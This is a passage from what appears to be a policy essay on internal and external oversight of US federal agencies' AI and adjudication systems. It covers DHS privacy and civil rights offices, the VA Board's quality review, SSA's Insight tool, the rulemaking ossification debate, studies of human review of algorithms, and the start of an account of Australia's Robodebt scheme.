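- **A privacy chief with status and independence.** Nuala O'Connor Kelly had no other job, reported directly to Secretary Tom Ridge and had Ridge's support. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of an assistant secretary.
- **Expert staff throughout the department.** Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and others with experience in privacy, and placed privacy officers inside operating units, including US-VISIT itself.
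- **An outside audience.** Kelly helped to create an advisory committee of experts, mostly from business and universities, to whom officials had to explain their decisions.

The case complicates the argument that external review gives insiders their strength. By 2008, nobody had challenged a privacy impact assessment in court, Congress had seldom discussed them, and OMB had left privacy to an analyst with little power. Kelly had to find outside support. The law called for an annual report to Congress on privacy, which Kelly interpreted as a right to speak to Congress directly. Kelly also kept the department and the White House from editing the privacy office's assessments and most of its reports. The possibility of a critical report gave the office leverage inside the department.

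The dates suggest that the advisory committee mattered less to the original assessments than Bamberger and Mulligan imply. Homeland Security announced the committee's first members in February 2005, but both assessments date from 2004. Senator Joseph Lieberman may have had more effect. He had written the law requiring these assessments, and in December 2003 he publicly accused the department of failing to do one for US-VISIT. The first assessment appeared early the next year.

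Two cases are too few to establish which condition mattered most, and the agencies differed in other ways. Homeland Security was new, so Kelly did not have to change old habits. One good assessment also did not mean that the whole department was careful. According to OMB's figures for 2006, after Kelly had left, 76% of the department's systems that needed an assessment had no complete or current one.

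Kelly's influence did not last because leaders' support for the post weakened, even though the law creating it had not changed. The post was empty for ten months, and the next privacy chief, Hugo Teufel, was less assertive and had less experience in privacy policy. A new secretary, Michael Chertoff, also moved authority over privacy policy to a central office.

### Critics the agency can use

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran Homeland Security's civil rights office in 2010 and 2011, calls bodies like Kelly's "offices of goodness." *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger 2014) defines the term as an office inside an agency that promotes a value the agency does not mainly exist to serve. Congress often creates one when members care about that value more than the agency does, and presidents create them for their own political reasons.

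These offices advise rather than run operations, so they need influence to get anything done. They also need to stay committed to the value they were set up to protect. Schlanger warns that someone must deliberately build and maintain both.

Independence and power can conflict. If an oversight office objects to everything, its colleagues will soon hold their meetings without it. To be invited, it has to be useful to the people it criticizes, perhaps by drafting a clear notice or finding a legal problem before a plaintiff does. At the claims agency, a statistician who offers a cheap way to reduce wrongful flags will probably see the next model at the design stage, while one who only sends objections may not see it until a week before launch.

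An oversight office can also become so helpful that it stops objecting. Outsiders can't easily tell this from success, because in both cases the office attends every meeting and nobody complains about it. An inspector general could learn more by asking for examples of systems the office has changed, delayed or stopped.

Bamberger and Mulligan found the same tension in their own recommendations. They wanted privacy staff to be independent, but also to work inside project teams and report to the agency head. A team is less likely to speak freely in front of someone who reports its mistakes.

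### The Chief AI Officer's two jobs

OMB requires Chief AI Officers to promote AI and also to manage its risks, and these goals can conflict. The Biden administration gave the officers both tasks in 2024, but the Trump administration has put more weight on promotion.

The White House justified the change in April 2025 by saying that the previous approach had been risk-averse and had imposed unnecessary restrictions, with officers "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". It wanted officers to remove obstacles to AI that would make public services better and cheaper. Agencies would hold people accountable for AI through the process they already used for other information technology, without new layers of approval.

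The policy is meant to separate the two jobs by level of risk. Officers should encourage the use of lower-risk AI and reduce the risks of higher-impact AI. This is sensible in principle, since a tool that summarizes meetings needs less scrutiny than one that stops benefit payments.

The objection is that the same officer can overrule labels and grant waivers, and so has a large say in where the line falls. Suppose the officer at the claims agency has promised the deputy secretary that the fraud model will be running by October. In September, the program head asks for a waiver because testing will take until December. To enforce the testing requirement, the officer would have to refuse and then explain the delay to the deputy secretary.

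The policy also requires agencies to assess how mature their AI adoption is, which gives an ambitious officer a way to show progress. The inventories cover safeguards much less consistently. An officer is likely to pay more attention to results that superiors can see.

The strongest case for combining the roles is that the officer hears about AI systems early. A program manager who wants to buy AI has good reason to call an officer who can help with the purchase, whereas someone whose only job was to find risks might hear about the system last. An officer who wants AI to succeed is also more likely to notice what is lost through delay. Leaving the claims model unused, for example, would mean giving up a tool that finds fraud nearly twice as often as investigators did without it.

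A better arrangement would leave the officer both jobs but give the final decision on waivers to someone else, possibly the governance board. The deputy secretary who chairs the board may want the system as much as the officer does, but would at least have to hear objections from the privacy and civil rights officials first. This would be slower, and an agency with hundreds of high-impact systems might need a smaller panel. Because OMB gives every agency's officer both jobs, there is little evidence from federal agencies on whether separating them would work better.

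### The cuts and dismissals of 2025

Two events in early 2025 tested how much protection the law gives overseers.

On March 21, Homeland Security announced it was cutting its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had about 150 employees, along with two ombuds offices that handled complaints about immigration. Nearly all the civil rights staff went on leave. The department said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement, and its spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, called them "internal adversaries that slow down operations".

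An office that investigates complaints will slow some operations, and sometimes it should. But the remark also shows the danger Schlanger described. The department's new leaders saw the office as an opponent and placed little value on its help.

Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights and two other groups sued in April, arguing that the department could not abolish the offices because Congress had created them by law. In May, the department told the court that the offices still existed and that it would hire people to carry out their legal duties. The statute therefore preserved the civil rights office in name, but it sets no minimum number of staff. An office with a few employees can still send Congress its annual report, but it will investigate far fewer complaints.

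The cuts are also evidence that external review does not reliably strengthen internal review. In January 2025, the inspector general criticized the civil rights office for having no formal process for overseeing AI. The office had drafted a framework for assessing AI's risks to civil rights but had not finished it. Biometric Update reports that the inspector general advised it to finish the framework and make sure it had enough resources for continuing oversight. Two months later, the department removed nearly everyone who could have done the work. The inspector general had identified the right problem, but the criticism was not enough to deter the department from making the cuts.

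The other event was President Trump's dismissal of inspectors general, most of them on the night of January 24. The White House emailed them, citing "changing priorities". Trump called such dismissals common. Ronald Reagan removed every inspector general in 1981 and later rehired some, but Congress had not yet required 30 days' notice.

Eight of the dismissed officials, including those from Defense, Veterans Affairs, Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, sued in February. The government argued that the notice rule could not constitutionally limit the President's power to remove them. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the President could give Congress notice and a reason, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

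In practice, the law gives an inspector general only a month's warning and a written explanation before removal. The warning is still useful because Congress can use the month to ask what the inspector general was working on. But a President who skips the notice may lose in court and still succeed in removing the inspector general.

The inspectors general's offices kept working after they lost their leaders. In the summer of 2025, the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, a former adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, as that department's inspector general. In 2026, the inspectors general's offices at Veterans Affairs, Agriculture and the Small Business Administration all criticized their agencies' handling of AI.

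Those reports are encouraging, but they covered fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as missing authorizations and unchecked medical notes. They cannot show whether the same offices would investigate a system that mattered more to the President, or have already decided not to.

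## Whether good internal oversight improves results under external review

An internal overseer with independence, authority, staff and early access should catch more of an agency's mistakes, but the agency may still do no better when a court or auditor reviews it. In 2020, ACUS advised agencies to keep outside reviewers in mind as they make and document decisions about AI, implying that this would help. Whether it does depends partly on what result the agency wants.

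### Four kinds of better result

Better internal oversight might bring fewer reversals on appeal, fewer critical findings from auditors, faster correction of mistakes, or fairer decisions for the people affected. An agency can improve on one of these measures while staying the same or getting worse on another.

Suppose the hypothetical claims agency stops payment to all 1,000 people its model flags each month, 850 of them wrongly. Two hundred people appeal, and hearing officers restore payments to 150, a reversal rate of 75%. The agency then hires a lawyer to read each appeal as it arrives and settle the 140 the agency is most likely to lose. Hearing officers decide the remaining 60 and reverse ten, so the reversal rate falls to 17%. The settlements get 140 people their money sooner, but they don't help the 700 wrongly flagged people whose payments are never restored. If the agency instead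 recorded every wrong flag and used the records to fix the model, its decisions would become fairer, but an inspector general could use the same records to write a harsh report.

Reversal rates also tend to miss claims that were wrongly granted. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a research report for ACUS by Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), points out that often only people who lose a claim can appeal. A judge can therefore avoid reversals by granting doubtful claims. The report cites two Social Security judges in the same office, one of whom granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. Both may have made many mistakes, but appeals would mostly reveal the second judge's.

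Speed can conflict with accuracy too. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, from the news outlet NOTUS, reports that pending requests for a second review of veterans' claims have doubled since President Trump took office. Deciding more claims would account for some of that increase even if the error rate had not changed.

Fairer decisions matter most to the public but are the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to examine cases that nobody appealed.

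### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a payoff rests on four premises:

1. Internal review catches errors early.
2. It leaves evidence of what the agency checked and found.
3. Outside reviewers give the agency credit for that evidence.
4. Agencies do not merely stage the review.

Internal review can help even if it leaves no records, because a court has less to reverse when a reviewer corrects a bad decision before the agency issues it. Records of the review also help the agency defend a decision that was already sound. Neither benefit is likely if the agency runs the review for show.

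### The Board of Veterans' Appeals experiment

The best test of the first premise comes from human judges. A veteran who disagrees with a decision by VA, usually about disability compensation, can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of VA. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent. The court can reverse the Board's decision or remand the case, which means sending it back for the Board to reconsider.

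In 1998, the Board set up a quality review program to measure the accuracy of its decisions and reduce remands. A team of staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions before the Board issued them. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board had sent a random 5% to 10% of drafts to the reviewers, or roughly 30,000 cases or more. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in everything except the review, and any sizable difference in later outcomes would be its effect. Without random selection, such a comparison would normally be misleading, because managers tend to send reviewers the hardest cases or the work of the weakest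 judges.

The study found no appreciable difference in how often veterans appealed to the court or how often the court remanded their cases. The estimates were precise, so the sample was large enough to reveal a worthwhile effect.

In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, two of the researchers reported that the Board's reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. The court sent back three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of error. Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate.

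The last two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the accuracy rate came from a random sample of all decisions, while appealed decisions, like Idaho's reconsidered budgets, are probably worse than average. The one-sixth figure is more damaging to the Board because the reviewers and the court had read the same decisions.

#### Why the review did so little

Ho and colleagues concluded that the program was probably ineffective by design. The team that was supposed to correct errors also produced the accuracy rate, which fell with every error the team recorded. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the Board's performance figures affected its funding, and it counted errors extremely leniently.

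Leniency would defeat the program's other purpose. If reviewers pass 94 of every 100 drafts, they send memos about only six. Even if judges correct all six, the other 94 go out as written, including many that the court would fault, so the remand rate can hardly change.

Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the program to placate outside overseers, above all Congress. David Ames, who had run the review office, came to suspect that its work was not helping veterans. VA's general counsel also questioned the accuracy rate in 2010, and in 2017 about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in how the Board was run. The argument about the Board's motives could be wrong without affecting the main result, which depends only on the random selection.

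In 2002, GAO had made the opposite criticism, that the Board's measure understated accuracy. Both criticisms may have been right when they were made. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that reviewers under pressure for a better number can relax their standard without anyone formally changing it.

#### What the experiment could not measure

The experiment could detect only the effect of review on the cases that were reviewed. The chance of a review may also have made judges more careful with every draft, but the experiment would have missed this because reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved equally. The high remand rate gives little sign of such care, but nobody knows what the rate would have been without the program.

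A remand also does not mean that the veteran deserved to win. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remands concerned inadequate explanations. Many remands come from an agreement between the veteran's representative and VA's lawyers, without a judge examining the case. Board officials complained that no statute defines an adequate explanation. Their complaint is reasonable, but a veteran who cannot tell why a claim failed has trouble contesting the decision. A remand also adds to a wait that already lasts years.

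By the time of GAO's review, the Board had a different quality program with some of the same weaknesses. Its reviewers looked for "undebatable" errors, and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. By that standard, 91.9% of decisions under the Board's newer appeal procedures had no errors in fiscal year 2022. From 2019 through 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the decisions veterans appealed. The Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors its reviewers reported. By June 2024, it had begun requiring judges to answer each memo in writing, according to GAO.

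### From judges to models

An agency that uses AI would have just as strong an incentive as the Board. If it both runs a model and decides what counts as an error, it can choose a definition that keeps reported errors low.

A memo to a veterans' judge corrected one draft, however, whereas fixing how the claims model treats surnames would prevent 196 wrong flags every month. A 5% sample of the month's 1,000 flags would include about ten people with new surnames, nearly all of them innocent. After three months, reviewers would have about 30 such cases, and the pattern would be hard to miss if anyone sorted the errors by type. The Board's results therefore probably understate what a sincere review of an AI system could achieve.

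On the other hand, insincere review would be harder to expose. An independent court had read the same decisions as the Board's reviewers, so researchers could show that the reviewers were lenient. No court reads the claims model's flags, so an outsider who doubted the agency's accuracy rate would have to find someone to recheck a sample.

Agencies can also use AI to review decisions. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest in The Regulatory Review that software might let agencies check every decision instead of a sample. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has a tool called Insight that reads disability decisions and flags possible errors. For example, it can flag a decision that lists a job as one the person can do when, according to another part of the decision, their impairment rules it out.

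The agency's own study of Insight covered about 50,000 cases at the office that hears internal appeals. Supervising officials returned 12.6% of cases for more work when the analyst had used Insight, compared with 21.5% when the analyst had not. Analysts who used Insight recorded slightly more errors per case (0.9 versus 0.7) and finished 4.7 days sooner, according to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019).

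These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the tool, and used it 55% to 60% of the time. Careful analysts may be more willing to try new software and would have had fewer cases returned anyway. The Board's program showed no visible benefit, but it used random selection, so its result deserves more weight than Insight's, even though Insight is closer to the subject.

Better evidence that internal review can catch errors comes from health inspections. Ho, Marcus and Ray describe a field study in which inspectors visited establishments in pairs and reviewed each other's work, and their inspections became more accurate and consistent. The inspectors saw what their colleagues saw, in time to discuss it, and reviewed each other's work in order to learn. The Board's attorneys reviewed decisions that judges had already written, and they had an incentive to keep a score high.

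### Evidence, credit and sincerity

Review does not automatically produce useful evidence. SSA extended Insight to the judges who hold disability hearings, expecting better drafts and fewer remands. The inspector general could not determine whether either had happened, because the agency had mainly tracked how often staff used the tool and which errors it flagged. At the Board, one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work. GAO could not verify the rate for two of four years because the Board had lost the underlying data. The evidence on VA's chat tools had a similar gap, because the department's system for reporting medical errors had no category for AI.

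SSA did much better when it designed its records to reveal patterns of error. Its internal appeals body created codes for 156 types of error that led it to send cases back. Staff could then see which errors were common in which offices. Some errors persisted because the agency's policy was ambiguous, so the agency clarified it. Reading one file at a time would probably not have revealed that cause.

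Whether outsiders believe internal evidence depends on whether they can check it. The Board's accuracy rate kept Congress "at bay", in the words of two of the researchers, although Congress could learn little from it about what the court would decide. GAO asked for the raw data and was much less impressed. Judges sometimes reward a good explanation, as when the Environmental Protection Agency won approval for the same fuel projections after explaining them more fully. But Idaho's own figures on reconsidered budgets helped the people suing the state. The Idaho case counts against the third premise only if a better result means fewer reversals.

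The fourth premise can fail even when the reviews are real. The Board's attorneys read the drafts and wrote the memos, but the program still served largely as a display because the Board measured its success by a number it could keep high without correcting many errors.

### From outside pressure to inside quality

Lawsuits may also improve how an agency works. In *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change*, Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2009) studied English local authorities, which run services such as housing, schools and social care. A person who thinks an authority has acted unlawfully can seek judicial review. English judges usually tell the authority to decide again and seldom award compensation, so an authority that loses faces little beyond legal fees and embarrassment.

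The researchers compared the number of challenges against each of 149 authorities from 2002 to 2005 with the authority's official performance rating, from zero to four stars. The average authority faced five challenges a year, though one faced 103 in 2002. The statistical model gave each authority an underlying quality score, which determined how likely it was to receive each number of stars. It also took account of differences such as population and poverty. Leaving those out, the result was:

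*quality = −0.051 × (challenges this year) + 0.032 × (change in challenges)*

The negative number means authorities facing more challenges tended to have worse ratings. The positive number means that among authorities with the same number of challenges this year, those with a larger recent increase tended to have better ratings. Platt and colleagues interpreted the second result as a sign that a sudden rise in litigation pushes authorities to improve.

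That interpretation is weaker than it first appears. If "change" means this year's challenges minus last year's, the same equation can be written another way:

*quality = −0.019 × (challenges this year) − 0.032 × (challenges last year)*

If two authorities each face 20 challenges this year, but one faced 20 last year and the other only ten, the model predicts a better rating for the second. That authority might have improved in response to the rise, or it might have had less trouble in the past. Either way, the predicted difference is small, about a tenth of the range of quality scores that earns three stars.

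Platt and colleagues were cautious about cause and effect. They acknowledged that something else might have increased both litigation and ratings, that nobody knows how long a lawsuit takes to change a service, and that critics said authorities could manipulate the ratings. They had more convincing evidence against the complaint that lawyers create the litigation. Having more publicly funded law firms nearby did not predict more challenges once they accounted for the local population.

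Their 42 interviews, mostly with local officials, help explain how a ruling can change what an authority does even when it faces no large penalty. Officials often welcomed a clear answer about what the law required. In one case, a court ruled that the London borough of Hillingdon still had duties toward young asylum seekers it had looked after as children, until they were 21, or later if they stayed in full-time education. Staff said that at least they now knew their responsibilities. But the ruling came with no money, and some authorities moved young people into the correct legal category without much changing the help they received.

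### Telling good management from good oversight

A simple comparison of agencies would probably make internal oversight look effective even if it had no effect. Well-run agencies tend to have good internal checks, but also competent staff, adequate budgets and accurate decisions. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, in this case good management, produces both of the things being compared.

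Agencies with strong internal review could have fewer decisions reversed in court even if the review had no effect. Suppose there are ten well-run agencies, where courts reverse 10% of decisions, and ten badly run ones, where courts reverse 30%. If eight of the well-run agencies and two of the badly run ones have strong internal review, the ten agencies with it will average 14% reversals and the ten without it will average 26%. A researcher who knew only those averages might conclude that strong review prevents nearly half of reversals.

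The 2026 audits of agencies' AI do not show whether safeguards improve results, because the auditors did not compare results with and without them. The AI use case inventories are too incomplete for researchers to make that comparison themselves.

OMB could separate the two explanations with a randomized trial. Suppose agencies plan to launch 40 high-impact systems in the same year. All 40 would follow the usual minimum practices, but OMB would choose 20 at random for an additional review by a team that the program's managers do not control. The team would test each system and could delay its launch until managers had answered every finding. The other 20 would get the same review a year later.

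At the end of the first year, inspectors general would examine 200 randomly selected decisions from each system, including decisions nobody had appealed, without knowing which systems had received the additional review. They would count the errors and note how quickly the agency had corrected the ones it knew about. Researchers would collect the reversal rates separately. Both groups would probably include similar numbers of well-run agencies, so good management alone would be unlikely to explain a large difference between them.

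A second draw could test whether outside inspectors give weight to internal evidence. After counting the errors, the inspectors would receive the internal review files for ten of the 20 reviewed systems, chosen at random, and then write their conclusions about all 20. If they judged agencies more favorably when they had seen the files, even where error rates were similar, that would show that the internal evidence had influenced their conclusions.

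OMB would need to randomly assign systems rather than individual cases, because fixing a model for one claimant fixes it for everyone. This limits the sample size. If systems' error rates typically differ from the average by eight percentage points, a study of 40 systems could reliably detect only reductions of about seven points or more. A study of 400 could detect a reduction of a little over two points. Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact in 2025, so the larger study would need nearly all of them and several years of launches. The smaller study would still be worth running, since a review that delays a launch by months ought to prevent many errors.

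### What ACUS recommended in 2021

ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (December 2021) followed the report by Ho, Marcus and Ray. It applies to agencies that decide individual cases, whether or not they use AI, and several of its recommendations address weaknesses that the researchers had found at the Board.

Reviewers should be free from pressure by the people whose decisions they check and have enough time to review each decision properly. They should consider the reasoning behind a decision as well as how it would probably fare on appeal. ACUS also warned against using appeals as the only measure of quality, because appealed cases may not be representative of the rest.

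ACUS described the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to choose cases for review. Random sampling suits a large agency, but reviewers may spend most of their time on cases with nothing wrong. Choosing cases with a known problem is more efficient but can miss problems nobody has thought of. The claims agency would benefit from combining these methods, reading a random 50 flags each month and another 50 involving people with new surnames. It could use the random sample to estimate the model's overall error rate and the other to check whether a repair had worked.

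The choice of cases can also be unfair. In the early 1980s, SSA aimed a quality review at judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits, then abandoned it after lawsuits and political opposition. A reviewer who looks only for benefits granted by mistake will teach judges to grant fewer, even if every correction is legally right. Similarly, an agency that checked only the people its fraud model had failed to flag would push the model toward flagging more people.

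ACUS told agencies to use AI to support their reviewers' judgment, not replace it, and to publish the standards their reviewers apply. Publishing those standards would help Congress understand what a 94% accuracy rate means. ACUS was more cautious about data, asking agencies only to "consider whether" to release case records with personal details removed. Ho, Marcus and Ray had suggested that such releases include which decisions the reviewers had read and what they had concluded, but ACUS left that out. Without those details, outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison that exposed the Board's program.

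Agencies can make the comparison themselves, and ACUS advised them to assess periodically whether their reviews achieve their goals. The Board had the records to compare appeals and remands for reviewed and unreviewed cases. If it had made that comparison in the program's early years, it could have changed the program long before outside researchers obtained the data.

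## When external pressure makes internal oversight worse

The Board of Veterans' Appeals satisfied Congress with an accuracy rate that revealed little about its decisions. Agencies also respond to outside scrutiny by writing documents mainly to protect staff from blame, by delaying or dropping useful systems, or by keeping awkward facts from reviewers. Critics of government procedure complain mostly about paperwork and delay, and many want fewer requirements. But fewer requirements can make awkward facts easier to hide, so an agency needs to know which of these problems it has.

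### Defensive paperwork

Officials often face more blame for a missing document than for a mediocre system. Suppose the program head at the hypothetical claims agency has 40 hours of staff time left before launch. Staff could test how the model treats people with new surnames, but this might produce a bad result that an inspector general could quote. Expanding the impact assessment from 12 pages to 60 carries no such risk. If auditors mostly check that the assessment covers every heading, expanding it is safer for the program head than testing the model, but worse for claimants.

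In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, explains how sensible guidance becomes rigid as it passes down an agency. Her example is a federal information security law that lets software teams choose from about 300 protective measures. A team picks the ones that suit its system, but its plan needs approval from several layers of managers, most of whom cannot judge which measures matter. A compliance officer who lets the team skip 35 of them can expect blame if something goes wrong, even if they were irrelevant. The team therefore has to implement all 300, which can add months or years and leaves less time for testing. Pahlka thinks that applying the law this way makes software less secure.

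Pahlka expected safeguards for AI to drift the same way, toward too much caution. That has happened in places. In 2026, the Office of Personnel Management complained about agencies that treated all AI in hiring as high-impact. But the Department of Agriculture ran most of its AI without the security authorization its own rules required. A burdensome process may slow down careful offices while careless ones ignore it.

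This is one reason to take seriously Pahlka's remedy, which is for agencies to hire and empower people who understand the technology rather than keep adjusting how strict the rules are. In Senate testimony, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), Pahlka said that good results would not depend primarily on how much the government constrains AI. For example, a compliance officer who understood the 300 measures could safely approve a plan with 265 of them.

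### Delay and abandonment

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the broadest case that procedure keeps agencies from doing useful work in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He writes mainly about regulations, but most of the argument also applies to AI. Each requirement takes staff time, and because the same few managers oversee many projects, even a small requirement can create a queue. Delay gives opponents time to lobby or to wait for the next election. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so even before anyone sues, agencies spend effort fortifying their decisions or choose weaker policies that nobody will bother to challenge.

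Bagley also argues that these burdens fall mostly on agencies that act. Someone whose payments stop because of the claims model can sue, but hardly anyone can sue if the agency never launches the model and keeps a method that finds about half as much fraud.

Bagley does not want to abolish procedure. He says that deciding how much to impose means balancing efficiency, legal rights and accountability, and that there is little good evidence about where the balance lies. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the argument has since caught on among "abundance" liberals, who want government to build and deliver more.

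Pahlka describes an official who told researchers that programs submitting health data could not use "algorithms". This would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis, but someone eventually corrected the mistake. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and Pahlka thought that President Biden's 2023 order on AI, read literally, would let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes.

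By 2025 OMB largely agreed. Vought wrote that AI had already improved public services and reduced costs, and that agencies therefore had a responsibility to find and remove barriers to using it.

#### Does review really slow agencies down?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether outside review has "ossified" federal rulemaking, meaning agencies can no longer issue the rules the public needs in a reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared the rules the Interior Department proposed before and after the mid-1970s, when courts, Congress and the White House tightened their control.

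| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Completed rules finished within about 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| Completed rules finished within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a final National Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department took longer to issue rules but did not abandon them more often, and it issued over 50% more rules per year in the later period. Fewer than 1% took five years or more. The extra time also produced fuller explanations. A 1959 rule answered any objections by stating that the department had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986, the Park Service spent nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White House.

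Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees began measuring too late, because agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal. Pierce cites studies that put the whole process at six to eight years. Pierce also argued that the problem arises with rules that have large economic effects, whereas most of Interior's rules were routine. Bagley added that agencies may be issuing many weak rules in place of a few strong ones. The Yackees themselves acknowledged that they could not count proposals that agencies were deterred from making.

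Other studies mostly support the Yackees. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes research that found barely any link between White House review and how long 150 environmental rules took. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints may even speed rules up at first, though the effect fades or reverses as a proposal ages. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), also by Yackee and Yackee, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and concluded that fears about procedural oversight may be exaggerated.

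On this evidence, review slows routine work without stopping it, and probably hinders large, controversial decisions much more. Delay also harms an AI project more than a rule about park signs, because the technology may be out of date by the time the agency approves it. Still, the 2024 safeguards did not visibly halt adoption. *The AI Adoption Gap* notes that the number of AI uses disclosed by civilian agencies more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, though better reporting explains part of the rise. Nobody knows how many more systems agencies would have launched under lighter rules.

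An abandoned system is not always a loss. Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and corrected a bias it found in early tests. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a different bias then appeared in a live trial, and the city dropped the project. Anyone who measured the harm done by review by counting cancelled projects would include this one, even though review kept the city from adopting a biased model.

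#### Matching the check to the risk

Agencies can avoid much of the delay by checking risky systems thoroughly and the rest lightly. Suppose the claims agency has 40 AI systems, four of which affect people's payments or rights. Giving each of the 40 a 200-hour review would take 8,000 hours, about a year's work for four people. Giving only the four a full review and the other 36 a two-hour check would take 872 hours. The agency could then double the time it spent on the four and still save most of the 8,000 hours.

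OMB's high-impact label is meant to work this way, but a program's managers have a reason to put their system in the lower tier, as the Small Business Administration did with its fraud pilot. An inspector general could discourage this at little cost by rechecking a random sample of the 36 each year.

### When a human check gives cover

Both supporters and critics of procedure like rules that require a person to approve each output, because such rules sound safe and cost little. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the requirement makes it easier for an agency to justify a flawed system. When the system fails, the caseworker who clicked "approve" may be blamed instead of the people who bought it.

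Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and then submit both to public review. The claims agency would have to prove that caseworkers catch incorrect flags before it could cite the caseworkers as a safeguard.

The best reply to Green is that people sometimes catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They also had other information about the families, which a caseworker who sees only a fraud score would lack.

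*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 people. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not show that pattern, possibly because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

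In a study by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where the people alone were better than the AI.

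A human check is therefore most likely to work when the person knows something the model does not and has time to use it. The claims agency could measure this by slipping 50 flags it knows are wrong into the caseworkers' queue each month and counting how many they reject. It would not act on any of these flags. If the caseworkers reject only five, the agency should stop describing their review as a safeguard.

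### Robodebt: keeping the law out of sight

The two best-known cases of avoidance both come from welfare agencies abroad. One was Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It used no machine learning, only simple automation based on a division by 26.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

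A student might earn A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that the student was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. It then issues a debt of A$450 for each of the 16 fortnights, or A$7,200 in total. The student owes nothing but has to find old payslips to prove it, and some of the alleged debts went back to 2010.

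Uneven earnings are common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness, pointed out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Robodebt wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

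#### The early warnings

Officials had doubts from the start. In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A colleague shared these reservations but felt pressed for time. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

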